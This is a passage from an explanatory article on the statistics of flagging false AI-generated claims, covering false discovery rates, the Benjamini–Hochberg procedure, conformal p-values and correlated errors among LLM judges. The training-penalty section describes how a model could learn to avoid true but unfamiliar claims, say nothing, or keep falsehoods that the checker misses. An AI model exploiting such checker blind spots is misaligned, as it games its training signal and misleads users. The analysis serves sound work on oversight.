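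The FDR is still useful here as a measure of the share of reviewing time that is wasted, but it is a poor guide to whether the team should grow. With a 5% cutoff, reviewers check an average of about four claims for every false one they find, but near the cutoff they check about 19. If a review takes ten minutes, finding each false claim near the cutoff takes more than three hours.

### Automatic removal

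If software deletes flagged claims from a report before anyone reads it, no reviewer will catch the wrong deletions. Each deletion must be justified individually, so the local false discovery rate is the right measure, with a limit of 1 / (1 + ω). A deployer that can only control the FDR should keep it well below that limit.

Strictly limiting false flags leaves most of the false claims in place here. If deleting a true claim is nine times as bad as leaving in a false one, the software deletes one true claim and 23 false ones, and the share of false claims in what remains falls only from 2% to 1.8%. If the two errors are equally bad, the share falls to 1.3%, but the software deletes 24 true claims. The original 5% cutoff would lower the share to 0.4% but delete 490 true claims.

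A deployer can accept more false flags if the software adds a warning to a doubtful claim instead of deleting it, because a warning does less harm to a true claim. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards against AI falsehoods, would allow an AI system to make almost any claim that it qualifies appropriately. It also notes the risk that every statement would come with caveats, which would irritate users. A deployer could delete only the worst claims, attach warnings to the next group and leave the rest alone, weighing the harm of a false flag against the harm of a missed error separately for each action.

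### Public accusations and sanctions

A false public accusation can damage someone's reputation even after a correction. If even one is unacceptable, the deployer should limit the family-wise error rate, but the checker cannot meet that standard on its own. At a family-wise error rate of 5%, it would catch about 5 of the 200 false claims.

The usual solution is to use a flag only to open an investigation. ICLR 2026 did this when it rejected papers for confirmed fabrications, and Evans and colleagues propose a similar system with several tiers. Software that is inexpensive to run checks any mildly suspicious statement, and only the hard cases get a full investigation. Because full investigations are rare, each can draw on more evidence, and the investigators can explain their decision in detail. The AI system under evaluation and the people associated with it should be able to present evidence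 in their defence.

The deployer can then use a loose cutoff for the flags and control the family-wise error rate in the final decisions. Suppose investigators examine all 650 flags from the 5% cutoff and have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly confirming each of the 490 false accusations. If their errors are independent, there is still a 39% chance that at least one true claim leads to a sanction. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000. The system would still miss the 40 false claims that the checker never flagged, plus any that the investigators could not prove false.

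The limit also has to cover a suitable period. A deployer that checks a new batch every week, with a 5% chance of a false sanction each time, has a 93% chance of imposing at least one over a year.

The false positive rate across an author's own references is what matters to that author. If a conference rejected any paper with a flagged reference, and the checker had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each genuine one, a paper with 40 genuine references would have an 87% chance of rejection. This would be true even if the FDR across the whole conference were low.

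The choice also depends on the size of the sanction. Evans and colleagues suggest that sanctions should rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood, and that evaluators should penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, which an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They would also treat many judgements as provisional and, where feasible, reverse the penalty if a statement later turns out to be true. False accusations do less harm when penalties can be reversed, so the deployer can accept more of them in order to catch more falsehoods. This works less well for public accusations, which people may remember long after they are withdrawn.

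### A penalty for false statements in training

Developers can use a checker to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Evans and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to be truthful if the feedback reliably penalises falsehoods. They also warn that human evaluators may accept false statements that are complex and hard to assess.

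When a checker's flags are used as penalties in training, its false positive rate and detection rate matter far more than the FDR. With the example checker, three-quarters of all penalties would fall on true statements, but a false statement would still be 16 times as likely as a true one to be penalized. Training compares the average reward of different answers, so it would push the model toward true ones whatever the base rate.

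The rates at which true and false answers are flagged determine how large the penalty can be. Suppose 5% of true answers and 80% of false ones are flagged, an answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0, and a flag subtracts c points. A true answer then earns 1 − 0.05c on average, and a false one earns 1 − 0.8c. If c is below 1.25, false answers still gain points on average. If c is above 20, even true answers lose points, and the model scores highest by saying nothing. Evans and colleagues note that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful, so developers have to reward usefulness too.

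The main danger is that the checker's errors follow a pattern, which those averages don't show. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that some models flag most genuine papers published after the models' training data ends. If a checker wrongly flagged 40% of the true claims that were unfamiliar to it, a penalty of 5 points would mean that the model being trained still gained points on average from familiar true claims but lost points on unfamiliar ones. It would learn to avoid the unfamiliar ones, even though they are true. A developer therefore needs to limit the false positive rate within each kind of claim, not just overall.

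A stricter cutoff protects true statements but lets more falsehoods through. At the cutoff for an FDR of 10%, about 80% of false statements would go unpenalised. The developer could compensate with a larger penalty, since 5 points or more would leave false answers with no net reward on average. But the model would still earn full reward for the kinds of falsehood that the checker never detects.

The FDR does matter if the developer instead collects flagged statements as labelled examples of falsehoods. At the 5% cutoff, 490 of the 650 examples would be true statements mislabelled as false, and a model trained on them could learn to reject true statements. Limiting the FDR to 10% would leave about 45 examples, 4 or 5 of them mislabelled, but the developer would lose the other 159 false claims as training material.

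## How does the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure decide which claims to flag?

The cutoffs compared so far depended on the base rate and on how the checker scores true and false claims, both of which a deployer rarely knows. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) needs neither. It takes one p-value per claim and a target level α for the FDR, and sets the cutoff from the p-values. But it assumes that the p-values are valid, whatever produced them. Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, give 5%, 10% and 20% as typical targets.

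### The procedure on ten claims

For a batch of m claims, the steps are:

1. Choose α before looking at the p-values.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at or below kα/m.
4. Flag the k claims with the smallest p-values. If no rank qualifies, flag nothing.

Suppose a checker gives ten claims the p-values below and the deployer sets α to 10%. The line kα/m then rises by 0.01 with each rank.

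| Rank k | p-value | Line kα/m | At or below its line? | Does BH flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.052 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | No | No |

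The largest rank that qualifies is 6, so BH flags the six claims with the smallest p-values. These include the fourth claim, even though its p-value of 0.041 is above its own threshold of 0.04, because BH flags every claim ranked below the largest qualifying one. A program that started at the smallest p-value and stopped at the first miss would flag only three claims, which is a different and stricter procedure. It is safer to start at the largest p-value and work down until one qualifies.

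The Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would flag only the two claims with p-values of 0.01 or less. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would flag five. BH is looser than the fixed cutoff here because more than half of the p-values are small. BH would be far stricter in a batch with few small p-values.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the procedure with a clinical trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine of the 15 p-values were below 0.05. With the Bonferroni correction at 5%, three results were significant, two for bleeding and one for allergic reactions. BH at 5% added a fourth, the reduction in deaths, whose p-value of 0.0095 was below its threshold of 0.013. The gap can be wider in larger batches. *Multiple testing* applies both methods at 5% to 279 p-values from a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, and gets 36 significant results with Bonferroni and 58 with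 BH.

The rule is older than the FDR. According to *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010), the statistician Eklund used it in the early 1960s for another multiple-testing problem. R. J. Simes mentioned it in 1986 as an exploratory extension of a test of whether all the null hypotheses in a batch are true. Gerhard Hommel then showed that it does not control the family-wise error rate, so it seemed a failure by the standard of the time. Benjamini and Hochberg later proved that it controls the FDR.

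### Why the rule works

BH relies on the same kind of estimate that earlier put the wrong share of the 650 flags at up to about 77%. A cutoff t produces at most mt false accusations on average, so if R(t) p-values lie at or below it,

estimated false share at t = mt / R(t)

At a cutoff of 0.052, we would expect at most 0.52 false accusations among the ten claims on average. Six claims are flagged, so the estimated false discovery rate is 0.52 out of 6, or 8.7%. At a cutoff of 0.30, the estimate is 3 out of 7, or 43%.

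BH picks the largest cutoff t at which this estimate is no higher than α. This is the same rule as the one in the table, because a cutoff equal to the k-th smallest p-value flags k claims, and the condition mt/k ≤ α then rearranges to t ≤ kα/m, which is the line in the table. Benjamini and Hochberg describe BH as choosing the cutoff that flags the most claims while satisfying this constraint.

The estimate tends to be too high because mt is calculated as if every claim were true. The error is small in the example batch but would be considerable if 30% of the claims were false.

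This is not yet a proof, because the deployer chooses the cutoff after seeing the data. If many true claims happen to get small p-values, R(t) grows and BH loosens the cutoff, so it isn't obvious that the average share of false accusations stays below α.

### The proof for independent p-values

The shortest proof, from Fithian and Lei and also in Wang (2022), *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, deals with one true claim at a time. Let R be the number of claims that BH flags and m₀ the number of true claims in the batch. The false discovery proportion is a sum of m₀ terms, one for each true claim, where the term is 1/R if BH flags the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The FDR is the sum of the averages of these terms, so it is enough to show that each average is at most α/m.

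For a true claim with p-value p, r is the number of claims BH would flag if p were replaced by 0 and the other p-values stayed the same. BH always flags a claim with a p-value of 0, so r is at least 1. It depends only on the other claims.

BH flags the chosen claim exactly when p ≤ αr/m, and in that case it makes exactly r flags. Both directions need an argument.

- Suppose BH flags the claim. Its p-value is then among the R smallest, and lowering it to 0 keeps it there. Rank R still qualifies, since the R-th smallest p-value can only have fallen. The p-values beyond rank R have not moved, so they still miss their lines. The number of flags is unchanged, which means r = R, and because BH flagged the claim, p ≤ αR/m = αr/m.
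- Suppose instead that p ≤ αr/m. With p lowered to 0, at least r p-values are at or below αr/m, and the chosen claim's is one of them. Restoring its real value leaves it at or below αr/m, so rank r qualifies in the real batch too. BH therefore flags at least r claims, including every claim with a p-value up to αr/m, and the chosen claim is one of these.

Now hold the other p-values fixed, which also fixes r. The claim contributes 1/r if p ≤ αr/m and nothing otherwise. Because p is independent of the other p-values, knowing r says nothing about p. Because the claim is true, the probability that p ≤ αr/m is at most αr/m. Its average contribution is therefore at most

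(1/r) × (αr/m) = α/m

The r cancels, so the bound is the same whatever the other p-values are. Adding up the m₀ true claims gives

FDR ≤ α × m₀/m

If the p-values of true claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the inequalities become equalities, and the FDR is exactly αm₀/m. In the example batch with α at 10%, that is 9.8%.

The ten claims illustrate this cancellation. Suppose the fifth claim, with a p-value of 0.045, is true. If its p-value were set to 0, BH would still flag six claims, so BH flags this claim whenever its p-value is at most 0.06, and the claim then makes up a sixth of the list. On average it contributes 0.06/6, or 1%, to the false discovery rate. For the seventh claim, the same calculation gives r = 7, a limit of 0.07 and a contribution of 0.07/7, again 1%. A looser cutoff makes a false accusation more likely, but each false accusation then makes up a smaller part of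 a longer list.

Another proof in Wang's collection addresses the worry about luck more directly. The cutoff t starts at 1 and falls until mt/R(t) is no higher than α. V(t) is the number of true claims with p-values at or below t. If the true claims' p-values are evenly spread, each claim counted in V(t) has a chance of s/t of also being at or below a smaller cutoff s, so the ratio V(t)/t has no tendency to rise or fall as t shrinks. The ratio starts at m₀. The stopping rule uses only what has been seen so far, so it can't change the ratio's average, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game can't expect to come out ahead by choosing when to leave. At the stopping point R equals mt/α, so the share of flags that are false is α/m times V(t)/t, which averages αm₀/m.

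Benjamini and Hochberg note that the p-values of false claims may depend on one another in any way, so the proof still holds when several fabricated citations look suspicious for the same reason. But each true claim's p-value must be independent of all the others. Otherwise, the guarantee needs a different argument or a correction.

### How the cutoff adapts to the batch

If BH flags R of the m claims, its effective cutoff is αR/m. The cutoff ranges from α/m, the Bonferroni cutoff, when BH flags one claim, to α, the uncorrected cutoff, when it flags all of them.

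So strong evidence against some claims makes it easier to flag others. If the three smallest of the ten p-values had been 0.5 instead, the claims at 0.041, 0.045 and 0.052 would have had to meet lines of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and BH would have flagged nothing. The evidence against those three claims would have been the same, but the estimated share of false accusations at a cutoff of 0.052 would have risen from 0.52 out of six flags to 0.52 out of three.

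When every null hypothesis is true, BH is almost as strict as Bonferroni. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations of this case, BH at 5% rejected 1.3% of the hypotheses in batches of four and 0.09% in batches of 64. Bonferroni's cutoffs for those batches are 1.25% and 0.08%.

With α at 10%, BH would flag about 45 claims in the example batch, of which 40 would be among the 200 false ones. This assumes the same bell-curve scores as in the earlier comparison of cutoffs, with centres about 2.5 standard deviations apart. It also assumes that the scores are independent and that a claim's p-value is the exact chance of a true claim scoring at least as high.

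With the same checker and the same α, the result changes sharply with the base rate:

| False claims among 10,000 | Typical BH cutoff | False claims caught | False accusations | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00045 | 40 (20%) | 4 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.0052 | 469 (47%) | 46 | 9.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.022 | 2,044 (68%) | 154 | 7.0% |

The cutoff is almost 50 times stricter in the first row than in the last. With only 20 false claims in the batch, BH would catch about one of them. The cutoffs in the table are close to those from the earlier formula for the required false positive rate, but BH finds them just by counting small p-values.

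Catching only 40 out of 200 is disappointing, but BH causes very little of the loss. The cutoff for a 10% FDR in the earlier comparison caught only 41, even with the curves and the base rate known exactly. Bonferroni at the same nominal level would catch 7 or 8. BH would catch about 65, with 16 false accusations, if α were raised to 20%, and 24, with one false accusation, if α were lowered to 5%.

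A better checker helps much more. In the next table, only the distance between the two curves changes, while the number of false claims stays at 200 and the target stays at 10%.

| Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate | False claims BH catches, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 8 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 40 |
| 3 | 91% | 94 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 141 |
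| 4 | 99% | 173 |

Between the second and third rows, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate rises by 11 percentage points, while the number of false claims BH catches more than doubles. When false claims are rare, BH uses cutoffs around 0.001 or lower, so a benchmark score at a 5% false positive rate is a poor guide to how many it will catch. Real scores may also stop following a bell curve that far into the tail, so BH could catch many more or far fewer false claims than these numbers suggest.

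### Estimating how many claims are true

The last column of the base-rate table shows that BH can be stricter than the deployer asked. With 3,000 false claims, the deployer asked for an FDR of 10% and got 7%, because BH's thresholds allow for all 10,000 claims being true. If the deployer knew the share of true claims, π₀, it could run BH at α/π₀ instead of α and bring the FDR up to 10%.

Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, turned the usual approach around. Instead of fixing the error rate and looking for the cutoff, he fixed the cutoff and estimated the error rate. This is where an estimate of π₀ comes in, and large p-values supply one. False claims mostly have small p-values, so the claims above some value λ, such as 0.5, are nearly all true. If true claims are evenly spread, a fraction 1 − λ of them should lie above λ. Counting the claims there and scaling up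 gives

estimated π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

Two of the ten p-values, 0.62 and 0.88, are above 0.5, so the estimate of π₀ is 2/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4, or four true claims out of ten. *Bon-EV* describes replacing the line kα/m with kα/(m × estimated π₀). At α = 10%, the new line rises by 0.025 per rank. The seventh p-value, 0.30, is still above the line's value of 0.175 at that rank, so the same six claims are flagged. At a stricter target of α = 5%, plain BH flags three claims, while BH with the estimate still flags six.

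With so few claims, though, the estimate depends heavily on λ. It is 0.5 at λ = 0.4 or λ = 0.6, 0.33 at λ = 0.7, and 0 at λ = 0.9, which would mean flagging every claim. Analysts often choose λ by eye. *In Depth Characterization of the Promoter Proximal Proteome*, a study of the proteins found near one gene, used 0.4 because the histogram of p-values was flat above it. *Bon-EV* describes how to choose λ automatically by minimising the expected squared error of the resulting error-rate estimates.

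A common safeguard adds 1 to the count of large p-values so that the estimate is never zero. For the ten claims, the estimate becomes 3/5, or 0.6, and BH again flags three claims at α = 5%. The three extra flags therefore depended on a very small count of large p-values.

The added 1 also makes it possible to prove that the procedure controls the FDR. With an estimate in place of the true π₀, each true claim contributes at most α/m times the average of 1/(estimated π₀) to the FDR, and that average could be very large if the estimate were sometimes close to zero. *Adaptive Storey's null proportion estimator* (2023) uses the fact that if X counts the successes in K independent trials, each with success probability p, the average of 1/(1 + X) is at most 1/((K + 1)p). The average of 1/(estimated π₀) is therefore at most m/m₀. Summing over the m₀ true claims then gives an FDR of at most α, provided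 the p-values are independent.

The method gains most when false claims are common. In the batch with 3,000 false claims, the estimate would be about 0.70, and the number of false claims caught would rise from 2,044 to about 2,257, but there would also be 95 more false accusations. In the batch with 200 false claims, the estimate would be about 0.98, and the gain would be less than one claim. A deployer whose AI system is mostly right can leave the method out.

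It is also an imprecise way to measure the base rate. In the example batch, with λ at 0.5, the estimate of π₀ has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. It would often fall anywhere between 96% and 100%, so a reader could not use it to distinguish a batch with 50 false claims from one with 300.

Dependence between p-values is the greater danger, and Fithian and Lei warn that it can make Storey's estimate fail badly. In an extreme case, a shared fault in the checker gives all 9,800 true claims the same p-value, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time it falls below 0.5. Hardly any p-values are then above λ, the estimate of π₀ is close to zero, and the adjusted procedure flags the whole batch, so 98% of the flags are wrong. Averaged over batches, the FDR is about 49%, compared with about 9.8% for plain BH. Real faults are milder, but a deployer that suspects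 its checker's errors are clustered should not use the estimate to loosen the cutoff.

### Reading adjusted p-values and q-values

Statistical software usually returns an adjusted p-value for each claim rather than a list of flags. The adjusted p-value is the smallest α at which the procedure would flag that claim, so the deployer flags every claim whose adjusted p-value is at or below the chosen α.

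The BH calculation multiplies the k-th smallest p-value by m/k. These products can be out of order, so the software works up from the bottom of the table, replaces each product with the smallest value in its own row or below, and caps the results at 1. The last column below repeats the calculation with Storey's estimate of 0.4 as an extra factor.

| Rank k | p-value | p × m/k | BH-adjusted p-value | q-value with estimated π₀ = 0.4 |
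|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.052 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.035 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.171 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.225 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.352 |

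The fourth, fifth and sixth claims share an adjusted p-value of 0.087 because BH always flags them together. It flags three claims when α is at least 0.04 but below 0.087, and six once α reaches 0.087. The function p.adjust() in the programming language R computes the BH column.

People use the word "q-value" for both of the last two columns, which causes confusion. Fithian and Lei define it as the level at which BH barely rejects a hypothesis, which is the BH-adjusted p-value, and *MultipleTesting.com* also treats FDR-adjusted p-values and q-values as the same thing. In *Benchmark of biomarker identification and prognostic modeling methods on diverse censored data*, however, the q-value formula includes an estimate of π₀. Even "Storey's q-value" can refer to the BH adjustment, which has no such estimate, as it does in *Improved drug-screening tests of candidate anti-cancer drugs in patient-derived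 xenografts*.

Dividing the q-value of the claim with the largest p-value by that p-value shows which one a program has calculated. The result is 1 for plain BH and the estimated π₀ otherwise. In the table, it is 0.352/0.88 = 0.4. The R package qvalue shows its estimate on a histogram of the p-values. According to R-universe's *Package 'qvalue'*, the histogram also includes curves for the q-values and the local false discovery rate. The histogram is worth checking because the estimate makes sense only if the right-hand side is roughly flat.

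*Multiple testing* warns that choosing α from the data can invalidate the procedure, and the proof above treats α as a fixed number. Adjusted p-values make it tempting to choose α last. For example, a deployer that had planned on 5% might see three more claims with adjusted p-values of 0.087 and decide that 10% was acceptable.

An adjusted p-value also depends on which other claims are in the batch. If someone removed the four least suspicious claims and adjusted only the other six, the sixth claim's value would fall from 0.087 to 0.052 with no new evidence against it. The adjustment therefore has to include every claim the checker examined, even the ones that looked fine.

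## How is a checker's verdict turned into a p-value?

BH assumes valid p-values, but most checkers don't produce them. Suppose a language model that judges citations reports 97% confidence that a citation is fake. Treating this as a p-value of 0.03 would be valid only if the model were that confident about at most 3% of genuine citations, and nothing guarantees that. If it is that confident about 12% of them, genuine citations get "p-values" of 0.03 or less four times as often as they should. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem for machine-learning detectors in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A detector may separate unusual cases from ordinary ones well, but it doesn't come with a known distribution of scores for ordinary cases.

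The deployer can measure that distribution by running the checker on claims it already knows to be true.

### Ranking a claim among known true claims

The known true claims form the calibration set. If there are n of them, the conformal p-value of a new claim is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as suspicious) / (n + 1)

For example, if 11 of 999 genuine references look at least as suspicious as a new one, its p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012.

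The p-values depend only on the order of the scores. An overconfident checker gives the same p-values as a well-calibrated one that ranks the claims identically, so the poor calibration that Kim and colleagues found in most citation checkers doesn't matter here. The deployer doesn't need examples of false claims. A bad checker still produces valid p-values, but it seldom gives small ones to false claims.

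The proof requires the calibration claims and the new claim, if it is true, to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. This holds if they are all random draws from the same population of true claims and the checker scores them all in the same way. Suppose first that there are no ties. The new claim is then equally likely to be the most suspicious of the n + 1 claims, the second most suspicious, and so on down to the least. Its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1. For any level t, the p-value is at or below t only if the rank is at most (n + 1)t, and the number of such ranks is (n + 1)t rounded down. Therefore

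P(p ≤ t) = ⌊(n + 1)t⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ t

which is the definition of a valid p-value. Ties do no harm, because the formula counts a tied calibration claim as at least as suspicious, and that can only raise the p-value.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new claim itself. Without it, a true claim that looked worse than every claim in the calibration set would get a p-value of 0, and BH would flag it at any target false discovery rate.

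The rounding makes tests with small calibration sets slightly conservative. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) give the example of 99 calibration items, where the possible p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on, so a cutoff of 0.025 works exactly like a cutoff of 0.02. To identify documents that a developer used to train a language model, they rank each suspect document among documents known to be absent from the training data, then apply BH.

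Niu and colleagues also use none of their calibration documents in building the score. A deployer that rewrote its prompt until few calibration claims looked suspicious would break exchangeability, because it would have fitted the prompt to those claims and not to new ones.

All the p-values in a batch use the same calibration set, so they aren't independent, and the earlier proof for BH required independence. Bates and colleagues proved that BH still controls the FDR in this case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a textbook version of the proof.

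### How large the calibration set must be

No conformal p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). To flag k of m claims, BH needs the k-th smallest p-value to be at or below kα/m, so it can do this only if

n + 1 ≥ m / (kα)

For the example batch and a target of 10%, this gives the following minimums.

| Claims BH is to flag | Smallest possible n + 1 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 500 |
| 45 | 2,223 |
| 10 | 10,000 |
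| 1 | 100,000 |

The amount of calibration data required depends on the share of claims that BH should flag, not on the size of the batch. A batch ten times as large with the same mix of claims needs no more data, and splitting a batch into smaller ones doesn't reduce the amount required.

These minimums are optimistic because they assume that every flagged claim scores above every calibration claim. The table's 45 flags are the number BH made earlier with exact p-values and bell-curve scores 2.5 standard deviations apart. With only 2,222 calibration claims, BH could make 45 flags only if at least 45 claims in the batch scored above the most suspicious calibration claim. In roughly six calibration sets out of ten, that claim would score too high and BH would flag nothing. In others it would score unusually low, and BH would flag too many true claims. The FDR guarantee holds on average over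 all possible calibration sets.

Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky calibration set can make the p-values systematically too small for everyone who uses it. They propose larger p-values that are valid for, say, 90% or 95% of calibration sets, though they produce fewer detections. A calibration set several times the minimum size also reduces the problem.

A deployer that trains its checker on known true claims normally has to divide them between training and calibration. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, avoid this split by training several versions of a detector, each without some of the data, and scoring every item with versions that did not train on it. With 1,000 claims, this lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/501 under an even split to 1/1,001. But the proof above no longer applies, and Hennhöfer and Preisach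 call the results heuristic approximations. A deployer that uses an existing language model as its judge needs this method less because it can use nearly all its verified claims for calibration.

### A checker that only answers yes or no

Many checkers give only a verdict, with no score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent checker in the citation benchmark, had a false positive rate of roughly 5% and a detection rate of roughly 47.6%. A checker with those rates would flag about 490 true claims and 95 false ones in the example batch, 585 in all. If it also flagged 49 of 999 calibration claims, every flagged claim in the batch would have a p-value of 50/1,000, or 0.05, and every other claim a p-value of 1.

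BH at 10% then flags nothing. At rank 585 its threshold is 585 × 0.10/10,000, or about 0.006, far below the flagged claims' p-value of 0.05. The checker would have to flag 5,000 of the 10,000 claims before a p-value of 0.05 was small enough. This is the right result, because 84% of the 585 flags are wrong and the verdicts don't show which flags are more likely to be correct. Some versions of the conformal p-value break ties at random, which would spread the flagged claims' p-values between 0 and 0.05, but the estimated share of false accusations would still be about 85% at any cutoff in that range.

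Now suppose the deployer has three such checkers whose errors are independent, and flags a claim only if all three call it false. A true claim has a 0.05³, or 0.0125%, chance of being flagged, so only about one of the 9,800 would be. A false claim has a 0.476³, or 10.8%, chance, so about 22 of the 200 would be flagged. With about 23 flags, BH's line is at 0.00023. The p-value of 0.000125 is below it, so BH accepts all 23 flags, about 5% of which are wrong. Two checkers would not be enough, because they would produce about 70 flags with a p-value of 0.0025, which is above BH's line of 0.0007.

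The drawback is that 178 false claims go unflagged. A checker that reports a detailed score can do better, because the deployer can choose a strict cutoff without requiring three successes in a row.

### Why three similar models are not three independent checks

Multiplying the error rates is valid only if one model's mistake on a true claim makes the others no more likely to make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with language models that picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right over 90% of the time on one benchmark. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

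If false flags on true claims were equally correlated, two checkers with 5% false positive rates would both flag a true claim 2.9% of the time instead of 0.25%:

0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.029

All three would wrongly flag between 0.8% and 2.9% of true claims. In the example batch, that is between 80 and 285 false accusations instead of one. All three can agree on at most the 95 false claims that each one catches, so at least 46% of the unanimous flags would be wrong. A deployer that assumed independence would still give each of these flags a p-value of 0.000125, and BH would accept them all.

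Larger panels have the same problem. The usual measure is the effective number of judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For a panel of ten judgments (five small open-weight models, each with two prompts), Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges.

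Nobody has fully explained why models' errors are correlated. Hard items account for little of the correlation in Kohli's data, and Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. Pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. In citation checking, one likely cause is that models don't know papers published after they were trained.

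A checker can also share errors with the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that accepted wrong answers because they would have given the same wrong answers themselves, especially when the other model came from the same provider. Shared errors like these lower the detection rate but don't invalidate the p-values of true claims. The paper recommends measuring each combination of model and judge separately against known answers.

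The safe way to use several checks is to treat them as a single checker. The deployer combines them into one score, such as the number of models that flag the claim, and computes that score for every claim in the calibration set. The conformal p-value is then valid however strongly the errors are correlated, because any shared errors also affect the calibration claims. Niu and colleagues do this with the passages of a long document, ranking the document's combined score among the scores of calibration documents. A formula would give the p-value if the passages were independent, but passages from one document share a topic and context.

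This again requires a lot of data. For BH to accept 23 unanimous flags, the deployer needs about 4,350 known true claims, and the three checkers must not unanimously flag any of them.

### When calibration claims are easier than live ones

Exchangeability fails if the true claims in the calibration set differ in kind from the true claims checked in live use. If the calibration claims are easier to recognise as true, their scores are too low, so true live claims look unusually suspicious and get p-values that are too small. Calibrating on older references can cause this, because some models flag genuine papers much more often if they were published after the model's training. If the calibration claims are harder than the live ones, the p-values are too large, and the checker misses more false claims but makes fewer false accusations.

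Small differences in score between live and calibration claims matter because BH's cutoff is far into the tail. Suppose live true claims score half a standard deviation higher than the calibration claims, while the scores of false claims stay the same. In the bell-curve example, BH at 10% would then flag about 49 true claims and 57 false ones, so 46% of its flags would be wrong. More true claims would pass any cutoff, and the extra small p-values would also make BH raise its cutoff from 0.00045 to about 0.001.

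Niu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with medical questions and answers. When they filled the calibration set with long answers, BH found more of the records used in training, but in batches where 10% of the records had been used, the share of wrong flags rose above the 10% target. Enlarging the calibration set from 1,000 to 10,000 records made little difference, at least for batches of 30. They also prove that the FDR rises by at most δ, where δ measures how far the joint distribution of all the scores is from an exchangeable one. This bound is less useful for large batches, because slight shifts in 10,000 scores can add up to a δ close to 1.

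If the deployer knows how the mix of claims has changed, it can give more weight to calibration claims of the kinds that are now more common. The weight w of a claim is how common its kind is in live use divided by how common it is in the calibration set, and the p-value becomes

p = (w of the new claim + total w of calibration claims at least as suspicious) / (w of the new claim + total w of all calibration claims)

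Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration references are old and 200 are recent, but live references are half old and half recent. Each old calibration reference then gets a weight of 0.625 and each recent one 2.5. If two old and six recent calibration references look at least as suspicious as a recent live reference, weighting raises that reference's p-value from 0.009 to 0.019.

Weighting corrects for a change in the mix of claims only if true claims of each kind still get the same scores as before and the calibration set includes every kind. If the set contains no recent papers, for example, weighting can't help.

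BH also loses its exact guarantee with weighted p-values. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, showed that these p-values may lack the form of dependence that BH relies on, and proposed a different selection procedure that does control the FDR. In all their experiments, though, BH kept the FDR below its target. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, showed that BH can exceed its target. In Lim's counterexample, which has eight claims and 80 calibration points, BH with a target of 10% has an FDR of 11.4%. The example requires one weight to be 137 times another. In the worst case that Lim's searches found, with even more extreme weights, the FDR was 51% above its target. Lim also gives a lower level at which running BH restores the guarantee. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, control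 the FDR by replacing the p-values with e-values, another measure of evidence.

A simpler remedy is to calibrate each kind of claim separately, for example references with a DOI and references without one. This requires no weights, but each group must have enough calibration claims of its own.

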